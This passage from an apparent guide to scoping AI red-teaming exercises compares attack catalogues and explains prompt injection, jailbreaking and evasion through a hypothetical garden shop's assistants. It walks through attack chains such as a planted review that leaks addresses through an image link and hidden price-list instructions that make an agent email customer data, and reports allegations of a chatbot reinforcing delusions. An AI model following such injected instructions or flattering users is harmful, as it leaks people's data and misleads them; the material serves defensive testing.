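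Under the guide, teams use the workshop's results to select attacks that are likely to succeed and that would seriously affect the business or important aspects of AI safety. The safety criterion is essential for protecting people outside the company. If the assistant helps someone poison a neighbour's dog, the shop may never hear of it or lose any money, so a team that counted only business losses would drop the scenario.

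### Harm without an attacker

The Japan AI Safety Institute also wants scenarios in which users come across harmful information by accident. NIST notes that people can misuse a system without being adversarial, and that some risks arise from how a person and an AI system interact. Recent lawsuits against OpenAI describe possible examples of such harm.

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in eight state courts. The states accuse the company of violating consumer protection laws, as AsiaOne reports in *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026). They allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violent attacks, according to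 *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI responds that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect.

A red team can use these allegations as candidate scenarios without deciding whether they are true. The allegations about medical advice and delusions involve no attacker. The alleged cause is the model's agreeable manner, which many users like. Testers who send single hostile messages would probably miss this problem. They would need to hold long, friendly conversations in which the user gradually says stranger things, and check whether the model keeps agreeing.

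The list a team starts from affects whether it thinks of such conversations. They fit NIST's entry on human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement. In the EU code, public mental health is one of the examples developers draw on for their wider list, but it is not among the four risks they must always assess. The OWASP AI Exchange's decision tree would not lead a team to these conversations, because they involve no attacker.

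User personas, which are invented users with a particular background and reason for using the system, can bring these risks into scope. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends them because they make it easier to imagine what different people would type and how the answers would affect them. The garden shop's team might invent a father whose toddler has just eaten a berry from a plant the shop sold. He types quickly, gets the plant's name wrong and wants a yes or no. The assistant should probably send him straight to a poison centre, but a test of carefully spelled questions about plants wouldn't show whether it does. Another persona might be a widower who looks after his late wife's garden and writes to the assistant every evening.

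The guide bases personas on the users the system's designers expect, so this method can miss anyone else, such as a 13-year-old using a parent's account. The team can learn who actually uses the assistant from customer service staff and past conversations.

### Starting from harms or from attacks

A weakness of Kumar and colleagues' advice to start from impacts is that people can only work backwards from harms they have thought of. Nobody at the garden shop would be likely to propose "the assistant quotes deleted reviews" in a discussion of possible harms, but someone working through technical questions about the search index could find it in a few minutes.

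A team that starts from attacks, by contrast, will examine the search index but won't think of the father and the berry, because no attack is involved. Published attack catalogues make this approach tempting because working through one feels thorough.

The garden shop's team can use both approaches and compare the resulting lists of harms and attacks. If a harm has no matching attack, either the harm can happen without an attacker or the team doesn't yet know how someone would cause it. If an attack has no matching harm, the team may have overlooked a harm, or it may be able to drop the attack. STEP 6 partly combines the approaches, because the planner identifies the data to protect before proposing attacks. But the guide also tells planners to look for concerns from the attacker's perspective, so harms without an attacker could easily get less attention.

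### Recording what the team leaves out

Teams may mark a risk "not applicable" because it can't happen, because someone else is responsible for it, or because it could happen but the organisation accepts it. In a useful record, the team specifies which of these it means, gives the reason, and notes what would make it reconsider.

| Decision at the garden shop | Reason | Review if |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude attacks through operating-system commands | No program runs the model's output as a command | A developer adds a tool that runs code |
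| Exclude theft of the shop's training data | The shop trains no model | Anyone starts training a model on customers' conversations |
| Leave poisoning of the rented model to the supplier | The shop cannot inspect the model, and the supplier has described its safeguards | The supplier changes the model or reports an incident |
| Accept that users can coax rude jokes from the assistant | Only the user who asked sees them | The shop starts publishing conversations |

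Writing down the reason for excluding a risk can reveal that the reason is wrong. The garden shop excluded a leak of medical records because it holds none. But customers who ask about sprays may mention their asthma or a pregnancy, and if the shop stores these conversations, it holds health information. The team should then put this risk back on the list.

A valid reason for excluding a risk may also stop being valid. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that an update to a model, prompt, retrieval source, tool, policy or threshold can invalidate earlier evidence, and recommends testing again after changes. Changes outside the system can also make a risk relevant. In one of the Exchange's examples, an AI system diagnoses skin diseases from photographs. Patients normally have no reason to fool it, but one might if a restaurant owed compensation to people whose skin disease came from its food. The team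 could then no longer exclude evasion for lack of a motive.

Some reviews should therefore happen on a fixed date. Under the EU code, developers reassess their whole safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident or near miss involving their own or a similar model suggests that the risks are unacceptable. The garden shop could likewise review its exclusions once a year and whenever it hears of an incident at another retailer with a similar assistant. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends a risk register, which lists each risk with its owner, status and planned treatment. The shop can list its exclusions there too, so that a named person is responsible for noticing when the reason for an exclusion no longer holds.

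A company might hesitate to keep such records because they could count against it in court. Florida's June 2026 lawsuit accuses OpenAI of suppressing internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. But without records, a company will find it hard to show that it considered a risk, and its next red team will have to guess whether the previous one rejected the risk or forgot it.

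## How the main attack catalogues classify attacks

The garden shop's team now has a list of harms and needs to find the attacks that could cause them. Several organisations publish attack catalogues, which sort known attacks into classes, so the team doesn't have to invent its own attacks. The publishers sort by different things, so the catalogues are not competing versions of one list. NIST sorts mainly by what the attacker wants to damage, and MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, sorts by the steps an attacker takes. OWASP ranks the risks it considers most critical. The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts by where an attack reaches the system and also records what the attacker needs to carry it out.

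### NIST: what the attacker wants

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's attack catalogue, also known as AI 100-2. It classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The type of AI is either predictive or generative. Predictive AI sorts or scores things, such as when a payment company estimates whether an order is fraudulent. Generative AI produces new text, images or sound, as the shop's assistant does. The main stages are training, when an attacker can tamper with what the model learns, and deployment, when the attacker can act only through the finished system.

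Predictive systems have three classes of goal, and generative systems have a fourth.

| Goal | What the attacker wants | Examples for predictive AI | Examples for generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability violation | Other users can't get timely, reliable service | Inputs that waste computing power; poisoned training data | Prompt injection; poisoned training data |
| Integrity violation | The system works against its purpose and produces what the attacker wants | Evasion; backdoors | Indirect prompt injection; backdoors |
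| Privacy compromise | Restricted information leaks out | Learning whether a record was in the training data; copying the model | Extracting training data or the system prompt |
| Misuse violation | The system gives harmful help that its developer tried to prevent | None | Prompt injection |

Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" in a broader sense than the everyday one. They count it as a privacy compromise if a competitor works out the weights of a company's model. In traditional cybersecurity terms, it would be a loss of confidentiality.

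NIST lists some attacks more than once because they can serve several goals. Its index for generative AI has 20 entries but only 13 classes of attack. Indirect prompt injection appears under availability, integrity and privacy with the same identifier, NISTAML.015. A team that works through the index entry by entry will count some attacks more than once. The index also has a heading for supply chain attacks, which describes a route into the system and does not specify the attacker's goal.

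The attacker's capabilities are more useful for ruling attacks out. For predictive systems, Vassilev and colleagues list six, including control of the training data, control of the model and the ability to send it queries. A backdoor normally requires control of both the training data and the later inputs, because the attacker plants a pattern during training and then includes it in an input to the finished model. Someone who can only send orders to the payment company can't do this unless they also control the source code of the training software, so the team has to check that route before ruling the attack out.

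Knowledge is a separate dimension because an attacker may be able to see something they cannot change. A former employee who read the model's parameters has no control over the model, but may still be able to design much stronger attacks than a stranger could.

The catalogue excludes failures without an attacker, such as the wrong weedkiller advice. It also excludes conventional attacks on the computers that run an AI system, which it leaves to older cybersecurity taxonomies. Within these limits, it covers only common classes of attack, from a literature that had passed 11,000 papers by July 2024.

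NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition on 9 November and is accepting comments until 18 December. The draft concentrates on agents and includes a separate index of attacks on them. It also replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", so a team that searches for "AI" may miss the relevant passages.

### MITRE ATLAS: the steps of an attack

MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer systems. In both, a *tactic* is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, such as getting data out, and a *technique* is a way of achieving it. Many techniques have sub-techniques, and case studies describe particular attacks. A team can use this structure to write an attack as a sequence of steps and ask where the shop could stop it.

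Since September 2025, ATLAS has also rated the evidence behind each technique. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines three maturity levels. A technique is *feasible* if it has worked in research, *demonstrated* if it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system, and *realized* if an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These ratings help a team decide what to test first, but they are a poor reason to exclude anything. "Realized" means that somebody has used the technique against an AI system, but that system may have little in common with the garden shop's. A technique may be rated "feasible" because attackers find it impractical, or only because nobody has caught them using it. A team that tested only realized techniques would prepare only for attacks that had already happened elsewhere.

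ATLAS changes quickly. The September 2025 version, 5.0.0, had 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, version 5.1.0 in November 2025 had 16 tactics, 84 techniques, 56 sub-techniques and 42 case studies. The number of techniques therefore grew by more than a quarter in about two months. Version 5.4.0 followed in February 2026, and release notes from ThreatConnect, a security software company, refer to version 5.5.0.

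Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that MITRE has since moved to monthly releases, and that a new filter lets users sort techniques by maturity. They also describe a project in which MITRE worked with companies such as Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase. The project contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies, and much of this work concerned agents and language models.

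Monthly releases help a catalogue keep up with new attacks but make exercises harder to compare. If the shop tests every relevant technique in June and another team does the same in December, the second team may have more techniques to test.

ATLAS also doesn't replace ATT&CK, the older catalogue. The part of ATT&CK that covers company networks has 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *Updates* (2026). An attack on the garden shop's assistant might begin with one of these, such as stealing a courier company's password, before the attacker writes anything a model will read.

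### OWASP: the ten most critical risks

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which covers products built around large language models (LLMs), is much shorter. OWASP (2026) published a new edition on 3 August 2026, with updated rankings and wider coverage of threats. Hundreds of security experts worked on it, and it draws on thousands of real incidents.

The 2025 edition had the following ten risks.

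| 2025 rank | Risk | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input makes the model follow an attacker's instructions |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals personal or confidential data |
| 3 | Supply chain | A third party's model, data or software is unsafe |
| 4 | Data and model poisoning | Someone tampers with the training data or the model |
| 5 | Improper output handling | Other software uses the model's output without checking it |
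| 6 | Excessive agency | The model has more functions, permissions or independence than its job requires |
| 7 | System prompt leakage | The system prompt contains secrets, and users can obtain it |
| 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index behind a RAG system has flaws |
| 9 | Misinformation | The model gives false information and people rely on it |
| 10 | Unbounded consumption | Users can run up excessive costs or slow the service down |

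Scopes often cite these risks by number, for example "LLM06" for excessive agency. The ranking changed in 2026, so the same number can refer to different risks in different editions. Writing out the risk's name and the edition year is safer.

Several of these entries describe faults or failures rather than attacks. Excessive agency is a design fault that makes other attacks worse. The garden shop would have this fault if its refund function could pay any amount to anyone. Misinformation can occur without an attacker. The list is helpful to developers because many of its entries describe something they can fix, but a red team still has to find an attack that exploits the fault.

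The ranking is for LLM applications in general, so a small charity that pays for each message its chatbot answers might worry most about unbounded consumption, which OWASP ranked last in 2025. The list also leaves out any risk ranked below tenth. OWASP partly makes up for this by linking its risks to NIST's work, ATLAS, CWE (a catalogue of ordinary software weaknesses) and its own separate list for agents. A team can start with the ten risks and follow these links to more detailed descriptions.

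### The Japanese list: what the attacker needs

AISI Japan, which also wrote the Japanese red-teaming guide, published the second edition of *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* in April 2026. It assigns twelve types of attack to four attack surfaces. The letters in the table are the institute's own.

| Surface | What it includes | Types of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Training data and the programs that train the model | C: model poisoning; D: data poisoning |
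| Model | Model files, weights and the memory of the machine that runs the model | I: code injection (hiding a program in a model file); J: post-training manipulation (retraining or trimming a model so that it loses its safeguards); K: side-channel attacks (spying on or interfering with the hardware) |
| Input | Users' messages, sensor readings and documents that the system looks up | E: evasion; F: energy-latency attacks (inputs that waste computing power); H: prompt injection; L: knowledge poisoning (planting false material among the documents) |
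| Output | Answers, labels and scores | A: model extraction; B: gathering information about training data and reference documents; G: prompt stealing |

The output is on the list because someone who studies enough answers can learn about the model, its training data or its instructions. The four surfaces overlap a little. For example, the institute lists model poisoning under training, but its diagram also shows the attack at the model.

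The institute records the capability that each type of attack assumes and the damage it can do. The garden shop's team can compare these capabilities with its attacker profiles. Prompt stealing can require only sending input to the model, which any visitor to the website can do. Model extraction takes very many queries, so a limit on queries per account makes it harder. A side-channel attack may need access to the machine's physical memory or processor cache. The shop's customers lack this access because the model runs on the supplier's computers, so the shop can leave this attack to the supplier.

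The institute groups 15 kinds of impact under the traditional aims of computer security: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Prompt injection can cause nine of the 15, from leaking data to making the model refuse ordinary requests. Knowledge poisoning can cause only one, a malfunctioning model. Using a review form to plant the false claim that a weedkiller is safe for dogs is knowledge poisoning, but using the same form to tell the assistant to issue a refund is prompt injection.

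The first edition, from March 2025, had eleven types. The only new type is knowledge poisoning. The institute speaks of two additions because it also counts data reconstruction, a new subtype of information gathering. Three types have broader names than before:

- "Training data-related info gathering" became "training and reference info gathering", which now covers the documents that a system looks up.
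- "Adversarial fine-tuning" became "post-training model manipulation", which also covers other ways of altering a finished model.
- "Rowhammer", a method of corrupting data by repeatedly accessing nearby parts of a memory chip, became "side-channel".

The number of impacts rose from 11 to 15. The new ones are leaks of output, abandoned tasks, unintended refusals, and failures of unlearning, where a model keeps information that its developer tried to remove.

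These changes came from 64 papers that the institute selected from four major security conferences in 2025. The list is therefore a good guide to what researchers have shown to be possible, but it does not rank attacks by how often they happen. OWASP's list is better evidence of frequency because it uses incidents, although it omits those that nobody noticed or reported.

### One attack in all four catalogues

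Suppose the garden shop's office staff have an assistant of their own, which can read documents, look up customers and send email. A supplier's price list arrives with instructions hidden in it, perhaps in white text on a white page. When an employee asks for a summary, the assistant reads the hidden instructions along with the prices and emails a list of customers' addresses to an outsider.

| Catalogue | Labels for this attack | What the labels describe |
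|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Indirect prompt injection, as a privacy compromise (NISTAML.015); compromising connected resources (NISTAML.039) | The method and the attacker's goal |
| MITRE ATLAS | LLM prompt injection; data from AI services, through agent tools; exfiltration via AI agent tool invocation | Three steps: taking control, collecting the data and sending it out |
| OWASP, 2025 edition | Prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency | The method, the harm and a design fault that may have allowed it |
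| AISI Japan | Prompt injection (H), on the input surface; reference information leakage | Where the attack enters and how it damages confidentiality |

All four catalogues have an entry for prompt injection, so security staff who know any one of them would recognise how this attack begins. But the catalogues divide the subject differently: NIST gives indirect prompt injection its own identifier, whereas the Japanese list has a single type for hostile instructions from a user and from a document. A team that says it tested "prompt injection" may therefore have tested only messages typed by users, in which case the shop would learn nothing about the risk from the price list.

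The catalogues also suggest different remedies. If the shop stops the assistant from emailing anyone outside the company, the last step in the ATLAS sequence fails, and the OWASP label of excessive agency may no longer apply. But the assistant still follows hidden instructions, so the NIST label of indirect prompt injection remains accurate. An attacker could use the same weakness to make the assistant delete the customer list. The NIST goal would then be an integrity or availability violation, and the impact in the Japanese list would be internal data corruption.

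Looking up an attack by its impact alone can mislead a team. The Japanese list describes the basic assumptions of particular published attacks, so a single row isn't a complete list of requirements. One row pairs prompt injection that leaks reference information with an attacker who can send input to the model. Read alone, that row would make the supplier in this example seem harmless, because the supplier can't use the office assistant. Other rows pair prompt injection with planted reference data, for effects such as compromising the whole system. The team should read every row for an attack before deciding that nobody in its profiles could carry it out.

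The catalogues differ more on misuse. If a customer tricks the garden assistant into explaining how to poison a neighbour's dog, NIST classes this as a misuse violation. The Japanese list does not include misuse as a goal and classes the attack as a "safeguard bypass", which it treats as a loss of integrity. That is a reasonable description of the system, which has stopped working as intended, but it makes the danger to the dog easy to overlook.

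### Cisco's attempt to merge the lists

*Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) is an attempt to put all of this into one taxonomy. Cisco is a large supplier of network and security products. Its framework has 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques. It also has 25 categories of harmful content, from malware to unauthorised medical advice, and separate lists of threats to the supply chain and to the connections between models and tools.

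The main benefit is that attacks and harmful content appear together. The team could describe the dog example as a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to ignore its safety restrictions) aimed at the animal abuse category. The content categories also cover content that no attacker asked for. Bad weedkiller advice would go under hallucinations and misinformation, but it doesn't fit anywhere in NIST's attack taxonomy or the Japanese list. A shared vocabulary may also help lawyers, developers and security staff in a large company notice when they are discussing the same problem.

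Chang and colleagues recommend testing combinations, such as whether various jailbreaks can produce each type of harmful content. Ten jailbreak methods and 25 categories make 250 combinations. Testing each one with 149 single-message attempts, enough to catch most attacks with a 2% success rate, would require 37,250 attempts, or about two and a half months at 500 messages a day. A team that merges lists still has to choose what to test, from a larger set of options.

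Merging also forces some awkward decisions about where to place techniques. The framework assigns each technique to one objective, although Chang and colleagues acknowledge that many serve several. For instance, they list detection evasion under supply chain compromise but note that it can support nearly every other objective. If the garden shop skipped supply chain compromise because it considered that its supplier's responsibility, it would also miss detection evasion unless someone had read the explanation. The merged framework also has no single label for the office assistant's attack, which still falls under two objectives, goal hijacking and data theft.

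The report compares Cisco's framework with the other catalogues on seven dimensions, and Cisco's own scores "Yes" on all of them. These scores are the publisher's opinion. For example, the report gives ATLAS a "No" for multiple agents and tools, although MITRE had added several techniques for agents three months earlier, including stealing data through an agent's tools. Chang and colleagues may have meant that ATLAS lacked attacks in which several agents work together, but the "No" would mislead a reader about the attack on the office assistant, which ATLAS describes step by step.

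For a small team, the merged framework probably works best as a final check. The garden shop could choose its attacks from the more specialised catalogues, then read through Cisco's objectives and content categories to see whether it had missed a whole area. If it used only Cisco's framework, it would depend on one company to keep the list up to date and would still have to translate its findings for a supplier that uses ATLAS or OWASP.

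### From a label to a test

Cisco's framework has a fourth level below subtechniques, which Chang and colleagues call *procedures*. These are the exact steps, tools and wording that an attacker uses. The framework doesn't catalogue them because there are too many and they change too fast. But a red team can only carry out procedures, so to test a technique such as indirect prompt injection, it needs specific procedures that the framework doesn't list.

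Two teams can therefore use the same label for very different amounts of work. One might hide one sentence in a price list, ask for a summary once and record that the assistant passed. Another might try thirty documents in several formats, with 149 attempts each, and find one that works. Both teams could report that they had covered NISTAML.015, although the first has shown only that one document failed once.

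The four catalogues supply much of what an attack scenario needs. For the office assistant, NIST supplies the goal, the Japanese list gives the access the attacker must have, ATLAS gives the order of the steps, and OWASP identifies the design fault to look for. None of them specifies which customer records to invent for the test, how many attempts to make, or whether an email the assistant drafts but doesn't send counts as a success.

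The team also has to examine parts of the system that no catalogue can cover. If the office assistant asks the employee to approve each email, the test has to include a busy employee who may click "yes" without reading. The software that turns the price list into plain text might discard white text on a white page, so the attack would fail before reaching the model. The team would then have to hide the instructions some other way to test whether the model follows them.

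## Prompt injection and other attacks through inputs

The instructions in the supplier's price list can take over the office assistant because any text a language model receives can influence its output, regardless of who wrote the text. Software cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words represented as numbers. When a customer asks the garden shop's assistant about a weedkiller, the software joins the system prompt, the retrieved reviews and the question into a single sequence of tokens. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, adds it, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Every token already in the sequence, including those from the reviews, can influence the next one.

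In ordinary software, a programmer can prevent a similar problem by sending a database a command and a customer's name separately, so that the database never runs the name as a command. A language model receives instructions and data in the same input. Developers put special markers between the system prompt and the user's message and train the model to give the operator's text priority. The shop's software can stop a reviewer from typing one of these markers, but it can't stop the reviewer from writing a sentence that sounds like it came from the shop's manager.

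Whether a model obeys an instruction injected into its input depends on its training. More training can make it obey less often, but the architecture does not enforce a distinction between instructions and quoted text. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

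People often use these three terms loosely. It helps to ask who writes the text, who gets hurt and whose rule the model breaks.

| Attack | Who writes the text | Who is usually harmed | Rule broken | At the garden shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The user | The operator | The operator's instructions | A customer talks the assistant into a refund that the system prompt forbids |
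| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider whose text the model reads | The user or the operator | Only the operator and the user may give instructions | A planted review makes the assistant leak another customer's address |
| Jailbreaking | Usually the user | Often a third party | The developer's safety limits | A customer gets advice on poisoning a neighbour's dog |

Jailbreaking works because a model's refusal to give dangerous help is also a learned habit. An unusual request, such as one in code or inside a story, may not resemble the examples used to train the model to refuse. The categories can overlap, since a planted document could also contain a jailbreak.

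Even specialists disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker announced a jailbreak shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and that the company replied that it wasn't a real one. A scope that says only "test for jailbreaks" could lead to the same dispute after the exercise, so the team should write down beforehand which output would count as a failure.

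Text that users paste in is another awkward case. Suppose an employee at the garden shop copies a supplier's email into the office assistant and asks for a summary. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI defines a direct injection as a user's attempt to override higher-priority instructions, and an indirect injection as one that arrives in material supplied by a tool. The pasted email fits neither definition, because the employee isn't attacking anything and no tool fetched the email.

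Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every published injection test but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies text that staff paste in as the weak spot. A team that planned its tests from the two standard definitions could easily miss this weakness. For scoping, pasted text belongs with indirect injection, because an outsider wrote it and the user is a victim.

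### Following a planted review

The planted review at the garden shop has to get through seven stages before an address reaches the attacker.

| Stage | What has to happen | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Planting | The shop publishes the review | A moderator rejects it, or only verified buyers can post |
| Indexing | The search software stores the instructions as readable text | Cleaning removes them, or the software splits them between two passages |
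| Retrieval | A customer's question brings up that passage | Other reviews match the question better |
| Assembly | The passage reaches the model intact | The software shortens it, or a filter spots the instructions |
| Reading | The model follows the instructions | The model treats them as part of a review and answers the customer |
| Output | The model writes an image link containing the customer's address | The address isn't in the input, or a filter removes the link |
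| Display | The customer's browser requests the image from the attacker's server | The site blocks images from outside |

Only the reading stage depends entirely on the main model's behavior. Much of the rest is ordinary software, which usually produces the same result every time, so the team can check it with a few tests.

Testing the stages separately also takes fewer attempts. Suppose the assistant retrieves the review in one relevant conversation out of five, the model follows it 3% of the time, and every other stage succeeds. The full attack then works in 0.6% of conversations, and 149 full attempts have only a 59% chance of revealing it. If testers put the review directly into the model's input, the same number of attempts has a 99% chance of showing that the model can follow it. They still have to confirm that a real review could reach the model's input.

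Attacks of this kind have worked on commercial products. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot through which an indirect injection could extract data without any interaction from the user. If the garden shop's office assistant reads incoming email automatically, training the staff not to click on suspicious links won't help much.

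### What has changed since 2023

Greshake and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Others had already shown that users could override a model's instructions, but Greshake and colleagues argued that once applications retrieve outside text and call other services, an attacker can affect users remotely, without talking to the model. They drew up a taxonomy of the threats and demonstrated attacks on applications they had built and on real systems, including Microsoft's Bing Chat.

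*Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) reports that researchers ran most early prompt injection experiments by hand. This proved that the attack was possible but couldn't show how often it would work. Testers now run thousands of attempts, many of them with automated attackers, and developers train their models to resist. The attack also has larger consequences for agents than for a chatbot that summarises web pages, because agents can act on what they read.

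Newer models still have the underlying weakness, but attacks on them succeed much less often. Anthropic (2026) reports that in a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts had an 83.2% chance of success against Claude Haiku 4.5 and a 7.1% chance against its successor, Haiku 5.5. A team will overestimate how vulnerable a current model is if it relies on 2023 demonstrations, and it may underestimate the risk in its own system if it relies on the newest average.

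### Success rates in late 2026

Gray Swan built its benchmark from public competitions in which people wrote injections against leading models. It kept 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, all of which had worked well against several models. The attacks are meant to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or send money. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results by channel, as does the company's October model report for Haiku 5.5, a small model intended for high-volume work. The table shows the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds.

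| Channel | Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | Claude Haiku 5.5 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Tool use | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 4.1% | 24.4% |
| All scenarios | 1.0% | 7.1% |

Haiku 5.5 looks as safe as the larger model if the team checks only the coding row. Its average of 7.1% would also mislead a team whose agent clicks through a supplier's ordering website. Earlier models had a similar gap. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when it operated a computer through the screen.

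The Decoder reports that no browser attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios in Anthropic's own software. A few months earlier, professional red-teamers tested the preceding model, Opus 4.8, in 129 web environments that Anthropic had kept out of the model's training. They hijacked the agent about 31% of the time before safeguards took effect, according to VentureBeat. A company that uses Opus 5 in its own browser tool can't assume that every attack will fail, because its tool may lack Anthropic's safeguards.

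A team with an email assistant has less evidence to use. The Gray Swan results have no separate row for email, and tool use is probably the closest category. OpenAI averages the results of its indirect tests, and TechRepublic lists emails, web pages, uploaded files and code repositories as possible carriers. Cross reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks in October 2026, compared with 99.99% of direct ones. Indirect attacks therefore succeeded hundreds of times as often, but the team has to test email itself because the average doesn't show whether email attacks succeed more or less often than other indirect attacks.

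The results also depend on details that a headline figure leaves out:

- About half of Fable 5.1's coding runs triggered a safety classifier, which passed the task to an older model, Opus 4.8. The coding row therefore describes the combined product. Anthropic found similar success rates whichever model answered.
- Anthropic reports that the strongest model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% within 15 attempts, and that most others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan ran the benchmark, but it tested the other companies' models through their public services, which may have had different safeguards.
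- Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts in the results that The Decoder reported at its release. Anthropic's September card puts it at 4.8%. By then the reported results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the increase.

### Attackers who adapt

The change in Opus 5's score illustrates a general problem with fixed attack lists. A model or filter may resist every attack on a list because its developers trained it on similar ones. An *adaptive* attacker studies the defence, tries an attack, and changes it according to the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), researchers from several laboratories found that such attackers could defeat jailbreak and prompt injection defences that had held up against fixed lists.

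If the garden shop buys a filter that blocks every attack in a public collection, the shop has learned only that the filter recognises those attacks. To test the filter against a determined attacker, testers need to know how it works, see what it blocks, and have time to revise their attacks over several rounds, so a team should ask for these in its scope. Two days to run a list, with no time for revision, is not enough. Fixed lists are still useful for checking whether an update has made a system worse, since the same inputs go to both versions.

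Adaptive attacks aren't necessarily strong, however. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models and ran it 200 times on each of 54 coding and computer-use scenarios. Fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Haiku 5.5. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts would be less than 1.5%, yet the benchmark's fixed attacks reached 24.4% within 15 attempts when the model operated a computer. The scenarios differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the older attacks written by people may have been better than the new automated ones, or the attacker may have learned tricks that no longer worked on the new model. A team should ask what an adaptive attacker was trained against and whether it could keep learning during the test.

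A red team should also check whether a reported success rate counts attempts or scenarios. In a similar test of Fable 5.1 on 14 computer-use scenarios, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded, or 0.07%. The two successes came in different scenarios, so the attacker succeeded at least once in one of every seven scenarios.

New benchmarks can find failures that older ones miss. The security company PromptArmor built a benchmark of attacks based on real attack chains and hidden in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. Its *FrontierBreach* describes the benchmark as the only known one with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services and has an interest in alarming results, but a single reproducible success would show that a perfect score on another benchmark doesn't make a model immune.

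### Evasion

Prompt injection relies on a model's ability to follow instructions. Evasion works on models that only sort things, and researchers can describe it exactly. Let *x* be an input, such as a photo, *y* its correct label, and *f* the classifier. The loss *L* measures how wrong the classifier's answer is. The attacker looks for a change δ that solves

maximise *L*(*f*(*x* + δ), *y*), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

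The second part limits the size of the change to ε (epsilon), so that the altered input still looks or works like the original. In a common version, no single number in the input can change by more than ε.

Suppose the garden shop starts refunding customers automatically when a classifier decides that a photo shows a damaged plant. To keep the arithmetic short, the classifier uses only three brightness values between 0 and 1. It multiplies them by the weights 2, −3 and 1, adds the results, and answers "damaged" if the total is above zero. A photo of a healthy plant has the values 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, which give

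2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.3 = −0.1.

The classifier correctly answers "healthy". An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.05 raises the values with positive weights and lowers the one with a negative weight. The values become 0.45, 0.35 and 0.35, and the total becomes 0.9 − 1.05 + 0.35 = 0.2, so the shop refunds a healthy plant. If each value can change by at most ε, the largest possible shift in any linear classifier's total is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which here is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3.

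The effect grows with the number of values. If a photo has 10,000 pixels, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01, an attacker can shift the total by 1 by changing every pixel by 0.01. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.01, a hundred times less. This is why a classifier can pass a test with blurry or noisy photos and still fail against someone who chooses the changes. Large neural networks aren't linear, but an attacker who can see the gradients can use them in much the same way to find the best direction for a small change.

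A dishonest customer could more easily send in a photo of somebody else's dead plant. The limit on how much an attacker can change an input matters mainly when the input has to keep its original appearance or function. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that caused classifiers to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs, and others that made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes. Before planning an evasion test, a team should check whether the attacker could get the same result by lying.

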